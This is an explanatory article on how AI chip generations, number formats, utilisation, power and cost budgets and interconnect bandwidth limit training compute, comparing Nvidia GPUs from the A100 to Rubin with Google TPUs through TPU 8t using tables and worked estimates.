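# How AI chip generations, prices and cluster sizes limit the growth of training compute

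## What decides how much compute a training run can use?

Developers train a large AI model by passing data through it in batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. The total arithmetic this takes is the run's training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so developers keep increasing it. In *Trends in AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and attributes the growth to more chips, better chips and longer runs.

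The chips are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and two families matter most here. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) were first made for computer graphics and can still do many kinds of parallel arithmetic. Its recent generations are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised, and Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* classes them as chips customised for the operations of deep learning. Google has a cheaper "e" line and a larger "p" line. The v5e has 16 GB of memory and the v6e has 32 GB, and Google's direct links join at most 256 of either chip into one group, called a pod. The v5p has 96 GB and pods of up to 8,960 chips. These figures come from *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by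 Google DeepMind researchers. The "p" chips are not always faster, since the newer v6e has twice the v5p's peak speed. Ironwood, the seventh generation, has no letter and comes in pods of 9,216 chips, a figure that the blogger mlkan takes from Google's specifications in *The Biggest Difference Between GPUs vs TPUs*.

### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measure the speed at which a chip does it. Many papers write "FLOPs" for both, so readers have to work out which one is meant from context.

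A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The BF16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. The research firm SemiAnalysis's figures for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack fit this rule exactly, at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, 5,000 trillion in FP8 and 10,000 trillion in FP4.

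These are peak figures, the most the circuits could do if they never sat idle. A peak figure is hard to interpret without its number format. Nvidia also normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the numbers involved are zero. Epoch AI halves those figures in the *Methodology* of its data-centre database because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

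### Four factors

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that goes into useful arithmetic. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which places legal duties on models trained with more than certain amounts of compute. The Commission accepts an error margin of 30%.

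A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation does about 3.4 × 10^26 useful FLOP. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s, or close to 10^15. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster does about 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds.

The same total can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with a trillion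 parameters on about 57 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Engineers measure utilisation by multiplying the tokens that the cluster processes per second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the combined peak of all the chips. Arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory doesn't count as useful. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, but runs can fall below that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia B300s. Its average over all steps was lower, at 18%, because the system ran slowly after each restart. At 20%, the 100,000 H100s above would deliver half as much. Failures can also stop a run altogether. The share of time that a run spends advancing the training is called its goodput.

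Number formats complicate both measures. The Beam figures and the benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) both use the BF16 peak as the denominator. A run in FP8 would look twice as efficient against that peak as against the FP8 peak. In totalling compute, the Commission and Epoch AI count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that moves from BF16 to FP8 can therefore record more FLOP from the same chips in the same time, although each operation is less precise.

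### Two budgets

Two of the four factors have limited room to grow. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so a run at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5, and few developers would wait years for one run to finish. That leaves the number of chips and the speed of each. If suppliers can deliver enough of them, two budgets fix the number:

chips = money ÷ cost per installed chip

chips = power ÷ power per installed chip

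The smaller result is the limit. "Installed" matters in both lines, because a chip needs a server, a network, a building and cooling.

Power estimates usually start from a chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most it draws under sustained load. Server power adds the processors, memory and networking inside the server. IT power adds switches and other computing equipment outside it, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that these three steps multiply power by 1.53, 1.14 and 1.4, so the whole facility needs 2.44 times the TDP of its GPUs at peak. For large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, it assumes 1.2 for the last step. The table applies these ratios to two Nvidia chips. The H100's server figure comes from Nvidia's eight-GPU server, which draws 10.2 kW.

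| Watts per chip at peak | H100 | GPU in a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone (TDP) | 700 | 1,200 |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 | 1,840 |
| IT power | 1,450 | 2,090 |
| Facility power, efficient site (× 1.2) | 1,740 | 2,510 |
| Facility power, other sites (× 1.4) | 2,030 | 2,930 |

The example run's 100,000 H100s therefore need about 145 MW of IT power, and a site with roughly 175 to 205 MW in total. Published figures often don't make clear which level they cover. For example, SemiAnalysis gives 1.87 kW as the "all-in" power of a GB200 chip, which is close to the figure in the server row and far below the power the site needs per chip. All these figures are capacities, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of them because of idle time and maintenance.

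The money budget limits compute in the same way. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, the 100,000 H100s cost about $5.5 billion to install, or $55,000 each, compared with the chip's release price of $34,000. This estimate is rough because the model applies the same cost per watt to every kind of hardware.

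The compute a training run can use depends on the chips' peak FLOP/s per dollar of installed cost if money is fixed, and on their peak FLOP/s per installed watt if power is fixed. A chip that is faster at the same price and power allows more compute under either limit, but new chips usually cost more and draw more power, which offsets part of the gain. A GPU in a GB200 rack has about 2.5 times the BF16 peak of an H100 but needs 1.44 times the IT power, so using it raises the peak FLOP/s of a site with a fixed power supply by a factor of about 1.75.

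Rising prices have also offset part of the gain from faster chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 was about a hundred times faster than its P100 of 2016, partly because it used smaller number formats. But it cost six times as much, so a fixed budget bought only seventeen times as much computation.

Epoch AI also finds that the power used per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat, because computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at about the same rate. A developer that doubles its spending on chips should therefore expect to need about twice as much power.

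### From chip to site

The formula treats 100,000 chips as 100,000 times one chip. That holds only if the links between them keep up.

An accelerator is a package of one or more compute dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the parameters and intermediate results. A server combines a few accelerators with ordinary processors. Nvidia and Google connect accelerators differently beyond the server. Nvidia's rack-scale system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs through switches so that any GPU can reach any other, and Nvidia gives each GPU 1.8 TB/s of link bandwidth. Google wires each TPU directly to its four or six nearest neighbours, which is cheaper per chip and lets its groups of linked TPUs, called pods, grow much larger. Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network technology for supercomputers, joins racks or pods into a cluster, and a site holds one or more clusters on a shared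 power supply.

Nvidia's product names make it easy to miscount GPUs. A "GB200" is strictly two GPUs and one CPU, so an NVL72 rack holds 36 GB200s, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, however, a report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs.

Bandwidth falls steeply on the way up. A TPU v5p reads its own memory at about 2.5 TB/s and sends data to neighbours in its pod at about 100 GB/s along each axis of the grid. Its share of the network to other pods is about 6 GB/s. Engineers therefore choose what to send over each link, and How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* sets out the main methods:

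- Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across chips. The chips exchange activations, the intermediate results, before and after each block of a layer, and cannot continue until these arrive. It needs the fastest links and for most models stops paying beyond 8 to 16 chips.
- Fully sharded data parallelism gives each chip a slice of the parameters and a share of the batch. Chips gather the missing parameters just before they need them and afterwards pool their gradients, the computed corrections to the parameters. Much of this traffic can overlap with arithmetic.
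- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass activations along the line. It needs little bandwidth, but without careful scheduling some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch.
- Pure data parallelism keeps a full copy of the model in each group of chips, and only gradients cross between groups, once per step. That makes it the usual choice between pods.

Whether communication slows a run depends on the batch, the number of tokens the cluster processes between two updates of the parameters. Under either form of data parallelism, the time for arithmetic grows with the tokens each chip handles, while the time for communication does not, because the parameters and gradients are the same size however many tokens there are. The arithmetic takes longer, and can hide the communication, when

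tokens per chip > peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ link bandwidth

To stay busy, each v5p chip needs about 2,550 tokens per batch when using one axis of the pod, or 850 when using all three. With all three, a batch of 40 million tokens, about what the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its V2 model, could keep some 47,000 chips busy. With more chips than that, each has too few tokens and spends part of its time waiting. Adding tensor parallelism inside the pod lowers the minimum to about 100 tokens per chip. Bigger batches also help, but past some size the model learns little more per step and training can become unstable.

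So the four factors are not independent. Splitting the same batch across more chips gives each chip fewer tokens, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s but unchanged links needs twice the tokens to maintain the same utilisation. Either change can lower utilisation, in which case the run gains less compute than the formula would give if calculated with the old utilisation.

### H100-equivalents

Sites hold different mixtures of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI divides a site's combined peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A GPU in a GB200 rack counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a TPU v5p as a little under half of one. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, with 824 MW of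 IT power.

The H100-equivalent doesn't account for memory. The think tank IFP points out that Nvidia's H200 has the same compute die as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The unit also leaves out the links between chips, so a GPU counts the same in a 72-chip rack as in an eight-chip server. It doesn't include precisions below 8 bits either, so FP4 performance doesn't raise a chip's score.

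These omissions can be large for inference, the running of finished models, which depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Training reuses each parameter across a large batch, so memory speed should matter less, but links still matter a lot. The unit also doesn't include utilisation. A million H100-equivalents at 20% utilisation do as much training per day as half a million at 40%.

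## How much more compute does each chip generation deliver?

Rubin, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2026, has about 13 times the peak BF16 throughput of the A100, its 2020 counterpart. Rubin also has faster 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point modes, which the A100 lacks. Its FP8 peak is 56 times the A100's BF16 peak, and its FP4 peak is 112 times. How much a new generation adds to a training run therefore depends heavily on the number format the run can use.

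The table below lists peak performance in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity. Most TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v6e* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)* pages, and from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a paper by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and other Google engineers. The row for TPU 8t, Google's eighth-generation training chip, comes from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). The Nvidia rows are per GPU, and "not given" means the maker's specifications omit the figure.

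| Chip | Year | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Compute dies | TDP (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | none | none | 32 | 1.2 | 1 | not given |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 197 | none | none | 16 | 0.8 | 1 | not given |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 | none | 96 | 2.8 | 1 | not given |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 918 | 918 | none | 32 | 1.6 | 1 | not given |
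| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 192 | 7.4 | 2 | not given |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | not given | not given | 12,600 | 216 | 6.5 | not given | not given |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | none | none | 80 | 2.0 | 1 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 1 | 700 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 8 | 2 | 1,200 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 278 | 8 | 2 | 1,400 |
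| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 2 | not given |

Google gives no TDP for any of these TPUs. For the v4, it instead reports measured power, which averaged 170 W and peaked at 192 W.

Without sparsity, peak BF16 performance rose from 180 quadrillion FLOP/s per Blackwell rack to 288 quadrillion per Rubin rack. Nvidia's pages seem to show a fall from 360 to 288 because Nvidia states the BF16 and FP8 peaks with sparsity for Blackwell racks but without it for Rubin racks. Rubin's advertised FP4 peak of 50 quadrillion FLOP/s per GPU is also a sparse figure, for inference, and the dense figure for training is 35 quadrillion.

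Leaving sparsity out makes sense. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that nobody used the version Nvidia introduced with the A100, because it required pruning and retraining the model. Rubin can apply sparsity to intermediate results while the model runs, which avoids the retraining, but Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy.

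### Where the gains come from

An accelerator does most of its arithmetic in matrix units, grids of circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP, so

peak FLOP/s = 2 × multiply-adds per clock cycle × clock rate

Chip designers can fit more multiply-add circuits on a chip by making the die larger, adding a second die, or moving to a manufacturing process with smaller transistors. A narrower number format lets similar circuits handle more numbers per cycle. The effect of higher power is harder to separate from these, because it allows more circuits to run at a higher clock rate. The columns in the next table therefore overlap, so multiplying them would count some gains twice.

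| Step | BF16 peak | Compute dies | Manufacturing process | Chip power | Fastest format on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e to v6e | × 4.7 | 1 to 1 | not given | × 2.8 (inferred) | × 4.7 |
| v5p to Ironwood | × 5.0 | 1 to 2 | not given | × 1.8 (inferred) | × 10 |
| A100 to H100 | × 3.2 | 1 to 1 | 7 nm to 4N | × 1.75 | × 6.3 |
| H100 to GB200 | × 2.5 | 1 to 2 | 4N to 4NP | × 1.7 | × 5.1 |
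| GB200 to GB300 | no change | 2 to 2 | 4NP for both | × 1.2 | × 1.5 |
| GB300 to Rubin | × 1.6 | 2 to 2 | 4NP to N3P | not given | × 2.3 |

The process names come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The last column compares the highest floating-point peaks in the first table, even when their formats differ.

### From v5e to v6e

Google attributed the v6e's 4.7-fold increase in compute to larger matrix units and a higher clock rate, Data Center Dynamics reported at the launch in 2024. The increase did not come from a second die or a narrower number format.

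Google's documentation doesn't quite explain how the v6e's matrix units and clock rate produce its peak of 918 trillion FLOP/s. The v5e has four matrix units of 128 × 128, which do 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle, so its peak of 197 trillion FLOP/s implies a clock rate of 1.5 GHz. The same calculation gives 1.75 GHz for the v5p. Google lists two units of 256 × 256 for the v6e, which would do only twice as many multiply-adds per cycle as the v5e, so the chip would have to run at 3.5 GHz to reach its peak. Four times the v5e's multiply-adds per cycle at 1.75 GHz would give the same peak and seems more likely, but Google hasn't published the clock rate.

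Part of the gain came from drawing more power. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the v6e as 67% more energy-efficient than the v5e. If this refers to peak performance per watt, the v6e draws about 2.8 times as much power.

The jump is also large because the v5e was a low starting point. It ran at 197 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 275 trillion for the older v4 (AIwire, 2024). Google had designed the v5e for cheap inference, according to The Next Platform's *Lots Of Questions On Google's "Trillium" TPU v6, A Few Answers*. The v6e is 3.3 times as fast as the v4 from three years earlier and exactly twice as fast as the v5p.

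Memory capacity and bandwidth only doubled from the v5e to the v6e, while compute grew by more. A v6e therefore has to do about 560 FLOP for every byte it reads from memory to run at full speed, compared with about 250 on a v5e.

### From v5p to Ironwood

When Ironwood went on general sale in November 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a tenfold improvement in peak performance over the v5p, in a post reproduced by TestingCatalog. In BF16, the improvement is fivefold. The tenfold figure relies on FP8, which Ironwood runs twice as fast as BF16 and the v5p runs no faster.

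The v5p does have a faster mode for 8-bit integers (INT8). The *TPU Hardware Reference* for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, gives a rate that works out to 918 trillion operations per second per chip. Ironwood's 8-bit gain over that rate is also fivefold. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI counts a v5p as a little under half an H100, which fits the INT8 peak, while the FP8 peak would give only about a quarter.

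The tenfold figure can be split fairly cleanly. Jouppi and colleagues list four FP8 matrix units of 512 × 512 for Ironwood, which together do eight times as many multiply-adds per cycle as the v5p's eight BF16 units. To reach the published FP8 peak, they must run at 2.2 GHz, compared with 1.75 GHz for the v5p. The factors are then:

- 2 from the second compute die
- 2 from more multiply-adds on each die
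- 1.26 from the clock rate
- 2 from the narrower format

At 2.2 GHz, the four 256 × 256 BF16 units listed in the paper would produce only half of the published BF16 peak. An earlier analysis, xpu.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?*, assumed twice as many FP8 multiply-adds per cycle and so calculated a clock rate of 1.1 GHz. The split of the gain between circuits and clock rate is therefore inferred, while the factors for dies and format are based on published figures.

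Power rose much less than performance. Jouppi and colleagues report relative TDP for whole pods, which implies that each Ironwood chip draws about 1.8 times as much power as a v5p. xpu.pub estimates that an Ironwood chip draws about 1 kW, based on Google's statement that a pod of 9,216 chips needs nearly 10 MW.

Google Cloud lists the same bandwidth between chips, 1,200 GB/s per chip, for v5p and Ironwood. At BF16 speed, an Ironwood chip therefore needs about 4,300 tokens per batch to hide communication under simple data parallelism, five times as many as a v5p. A batch of 40 million tokens could keep about 47,000 v5p chips busy, but only about 9,400 Ironwood chips. Both sets of chips have the same combined peak speed, so switching to Ironwood adds no usable compute without a larger batch or more tensor parallelism.

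Google's next training chip, TPU 8t, doubles the bandwidth of these links. Google announced it in April 2026 and still lists it as coming soon. Gupta and Mugazambi give only its FP4 peak and write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units. If they mean double the FP8 throughput, the chip's FP8 peak should be about 6,300 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.4 times Ironwood's. Google's claim of nearly three times the compute per pod compares FP4 on TPU 8t with FP8 on Ironwood.

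Memory bandwidth falls by about 12% from Ironwood to TPU 8t, which has six stacks of HBM instead of eight. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers told the Hot Chips conference that they made this choice because training needs less memory per unit of compute than inference does. Gupta and Mugazambi don't name the manufacturing process, but heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that TSMC apparently makes at least the compute dies with 2 nm technology.

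### From Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin

A die can be no larger than the area a lithography machine can print at once, called the reticle limit. The H100's single die is close to that limit. For Blackwell, Nvidia put two dies of about that size in one package and joined them so that software treats them as one GPU.

Most of the GB200's gain over the H100 comes from putting a second die in each package. BF16 performance rose 2.5-fold per package but only 1.26-fold per die. The transistor count per package rose 2.6-fold, from 80 billion to 208 billion, so BF16 performance per transistor stayed about the same. The GB200 uses TSMC's 4NP process, a refinement of the H100's 4N, which left little room for a gain from smaller transistors. Beyond these gains, the new FP4 mode doubled the chip's highest peak performance.

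Nvidia raised the headline FP4 peak of the GB300, also called Blackwell Ultra, to 1.5 times the GB200's without changing the manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists two reticle-sized dies on 4NP for both versions, with 200 W more power for the GB300. Nvidia also made other kinds of arithmetic much slower. Per rack, the peak for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use, fell from 2,880 trillion FLOP/s to 100 trillion, and the INT8 peak fell to a small fraction of what it was. The BF16 and FP8 peaks are the same as the GB200's, so a training run in those formats gets more memory from a GB300 but no extra peak performance.

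Rubin moves to a newer process, N3P, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Like Blackwell, it has two dies, but it has 1.6 times as many transistors. Its peak BF16 throughput also rises 1.6-fold, while its peak FP8 throughput rises 3.5-fold. Ibarra and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Rubin's matrix units, which do twice as many FP8 and FP4 operations per cycle as Blackwell's. The remaining factor of 1.75 in the FP8 increase comes from a larger number of units and probably a higher clock rate.

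Rubin's FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, whereas halving the bits usually doubles the speed. A Rubin GPU gives a developer 1.6 times as much compute as a GB200 when training in BF16, and 3.5 times as much in FP8. In H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit peaks, a Rubin GPU counts as 8.8, compared with 2.5 for a GB200 or GB300 and 2.3 for an Ironwood chip.

It is uncertain how much of this comes from higher power, because Nvidia's specifications give no TDP for Rubin. The user-written AgentWiki gives about 1.8 kW and 2.3 kW for two operating modes, or 1.3 to 1.6 times the GB300's rating. These figures are weak evidence, but a large increase in power would fit the pattern of earlier generations.

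Nvidia has also lowered some of Rubin's specifications since it first described the chip. It originally gave a memory bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s and a link bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s per GPU, but the current product page lists 19.2 and 3 TB/s. SemiAnalysis had expected memory bandwidth closer to 20 TB/s in the first shipments because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted. Both current figures are still well above Blackwell's 8 and 1.8 TB/s, but the reductions are a reason to treat the specifications of unreleased chips, including TPU 8t, as provisional.

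### Which formats does frontier training use?

FP8 is the best-documented format for recent large runs. DeepSeek described FP8 training for its V3 model in December 2024, and Meta said in April 2025 that it was using FP8 to train its largest Llama 4 model. Both cases fit Epoch AI's assumption that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. But developers rarely disclose the format of their largest runs, and BF16 is still in use. Google Cloud offers training recipes for Ironwood in both FP8 and BF16.

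In an "FP8 run", developers use FP8 for the large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic, and keep more sensitive steps in wider formats. Even a perfectly efficient run would therefore fall slightly short of the chip's peak FP8 throughput.

There is less evidence for training in FP4. Nvidia researchers reported in September 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in NVFP4, Nvidia's version of the format, with results close to those of FP8. The test was substantial, but it used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, hundreds of times less than a run on 100,000 H100s. Nvidia and Google now sell or have announced chips for FP4 training, and Nvidia lists a separate peak speed for FP4 training on Rubin. Google's engineers said at Hot Chips that some functions don't suit FP4, so TPU 8t has to handle a mixture of precisions.

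For 2025 and 2026, the FP8 column is therefore the most reasonable basis for comparing what chips add to frontier training. It shows an 8.8-fold gain over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. The BF16 column shows a 4-fold gain, and a developer that moved from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin would see a nominal gain of nearly 18-fold.

### A hundredfold in eight years

Jouppi and colleagues report that the peak performance of Google's training chips rose a hundredfold between 2017 and 2025, from 46 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for TPU v2 to 4,614 trillion in FP8 for Ironwood. They also report that the increase in BF16 alone was fiftyfold. The hundredfold increase is equivalent to 78% growth per year, and the fiftyfold increase to 63%.

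BF16 performance rose tenfold in the six years from TPU v2 to v5p, or about 47% a year, and then fivefold in the two years to Ironwood. Memory capacity and bandwidth each grew only about tenfold over the whole period.

The basic design hardly changed. Every training TPU in the paper has two large processing cores, and Google mainly enlarged their components and added more of them. The paper, written by Google employees, presents this as a strength because software written for one generation carries over to the next. The hundredfold gain therefore came mostly from larger matrix units, better manufacturing, higher power and number formats with fewer bits.

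The five generations are v2, v3, v4, v5p and Ironwood. Trillium (v6e) is left out because, according to a footnote, it is focused on inference. But Google trained Gemini 2.0, its flagship model at the time, on Trillium, as TechRadar reported. Google Cloud's documentation also describes the chip as suited to training, fine-tuning and serving.

The two accounts are compatible if "focused on inference" refers to Trillium's design. Trillium has a third of the v5p's memory and much smaller pods, which make it less convenient for training very large models. Google's labels have also shifted in the other direction. Google Cloud introduced Ironwood in 2025 as "built for inference", and a year later Jouppi and colleagues counted it as a training chip.

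Estimates of the compute Google can train with should therefore include chips it markets for inference. Leaving out Trillium (v6e) also makes Ironwood's improvement look larger. Ironwood's peak BF16 performance is five times that of the v5p, released two years earlier, and 2.5 times that of Trillium, released one year earlier. The annual growth is similar in both comparisons, at about 2.2-fold and 2.5-fold, but much of the gain over the v5p had already arrived with Trillium.

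### The long-run trend

Nvidia's and Google's best chips have recently improved faster than AI hardware as a whole. Epoch AI's Rahman (2024) found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year. He treats specialised matrix units and narrower number formats as a source of additional gains. His analysis uses a database of more than 170 accelerators, including many besides the leading chips.

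From the A100 to Rubin, BF16 performance per package grew by 53% a year, but Rubin has two dies to the A100's one. Per die, performance rose 6.4-fold in six years, or 36% a year, the same as Rahman's trend. The exact match is partly luck, since it depends on just two chips, but it suggests that Nvidia has beaten the long-run rate in BF16 by putting more silicon in each package. The second die must raise the package's cost and power use, because it needs its own wafer area and electricity.

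Narrower number formats have added more compute than the second die did. Peak performance grew 96% a year from the A100 in BF16 to Rubin in FP8. Narrowing formats further can add only limited gains, because each step halves the number of bits. After the moves from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, only 2-bit and 1-bit numbers remain, which can represent four values and two values respectively.

### Nvidia's roadmap

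Nvidia's next announced chips use more silicon per package. Its March 2025 roadmap lists Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and the Feynman generation for 2028.

TechSpot describes Rubin Ultra as a package with four reticle-sized dies, sold in a system called the NVL576. Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU at the time, so the 576 refers to dies and the system has 144 packages. Nvidia promised 5 quintillion FLOP/s in FP8 for the whole system, or about 35 quadrillion per package. That is twice Rubin's peak from twice as many dies, so peak compute per die does not increase. A buyer with a fixed power supply would benefit only if each die used less power.

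Ibarra and colleagues regard Rubin as a modest revision of Blackwell that can run much of the same low-level software, and Feynman as a new architecture. Feynman will stack dies on top of each other, as Nvidia's competitor AMD already does. Programmers will have to rewrite many of the routines that do the chip's arithmetic, as they did when Blackwell replaced Hopper, so early Feynman systems may take longer to approach their peak performance.

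## How much energy does a unit of training work take?

An H100 draws up to 700 W and a GPU in a GB200 rack up to 1,200 W, but the newer chip needs about a third less energy for each operation. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing speed by power gives the work done per joule:

FLOP per joule = peak FLOP/s ÷ watts

The table gives the result in trillions of FLOP per joule, using peak speeds without sparsity and each chip's TDP.

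| Chip | Power (W) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | none | none |
| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 | none |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.3 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.7 |
| Rubin, low-power mode | 1,800 (unofficial) | 2.22 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Rubin, high-power mode | 2,300 (unofficial) | 1.74 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| Ironwood | about 1,080 | 2.1 | 4.3 | none |

Google's launch post, *Ironwood* (2025), gives a pod's power as nearly 10 MW. The Ironwood row is based on that figure divided by the pod's 9,216 chips. If the figure includes power for the host processors, the row understates the chip's energy efficiency.

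From the A100 to the GB200, power per chip tripled, but the energy per BF16 operation fell from 1.28 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 0.48, so each joule does 2.7 times as much work. The GB300 is less energy-efficient than the GB200 in BF16 and FP8, because it draws more power but is faster only in FP4.

Rubin's two power figures come from the user-written AgentWiki, but the higher one, 2,300 W, has some other support. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) relays a SemiAnalysis calculation in which FP8 performance per watt rose 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. The H100 and GB200 rows give the same 47%, and the 83% matches a Rubin GPU that draws 2,300 W. At that power, a Rubin GPU would do 17% less BF16 work per joule than a GB200, and at 1,800 W it would do only 7% more. Rubin therefore saves a lot of energy when training in FP8 or FP4, but little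 or none in BF16.

Running the same silicon at lower power also improves energy efficiency. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, compares the H100 with the B200, a Blackwell version rated at 1,000 W. The B200 is 62% more energy-efficient than the H100, while the GB200 is 47% more efficient. The B200 is about a tenth slower than the GB200 but uses a sixth less power. Higher clock rates generally need higher voltages, so the last part of a chip's speed takes the most energy.

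Nvidia advertises much larger gains, but for running finished models (inference) rather than training them. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when running a model as an agent. EPRI sets aside a similar 25-fold claim for the B200, also for inference, and recommends comparing peak performance for large training runs.

### Google's thirtyfold gain

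Jouppi and colleagues report the peak performance per watt of TDP for whole pods, relative to TPU v2. The second row of this table gives Ironwood's figure recalculated in BF16.

| | v2 (2017) | v3 (2018) | v4 (2021) | v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 29.3 |
| In BF16 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 14.7 |

The published series jumps 5.6-fold from v5p to Ironwood, which the paper rounds to six. This increase is based on Ironwood's FP8 speed, whereas the v5p runs FP8 no faster than BF16. According to the same paper, a pod's BF16 peak rose from 4.1 to 21.3 quintillion FLOP/s, or 5.2-fold, and its TDP rose from 67 to 123 times that of a v2 pod, or 1.84-fold. BF16 peak FLOP/s per watt of TDP therefore rose about 2.8-fold.

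Over all eight years, the gain is 53% a year as published and 40% a year in BF16. The gain varied between generations, and the v5p improved on the v4 by only 6%.

Google also claims in its launch post that Ironwood has twice the performance per watt of Trillium (v6e), and its efficiency chart uses peak FP8 performance per watt of TDP. If the claim uses the same measure, Ironwood's TDP would be 2.5 times Trillium's, because its FP8 peak is five times as high. Ironwood's BF16 peak is also 2.5 times Trillium's, so it would do about as much BF16 work per joule, and the whole improvement would come from FP8.

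Measurements from Google's data centres fall between the two versions of the v5p comparison. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reports that, for chips in service in January 2026, emissions from electricity fell from 712 grams per 10^18 FLOP on the v5p to 195 on Ironwood, before any credit for clean-energy purchases. Google applied the same average carbon intensity to both chips, so energy per operation must have fallen by the same factor of about 3.7.

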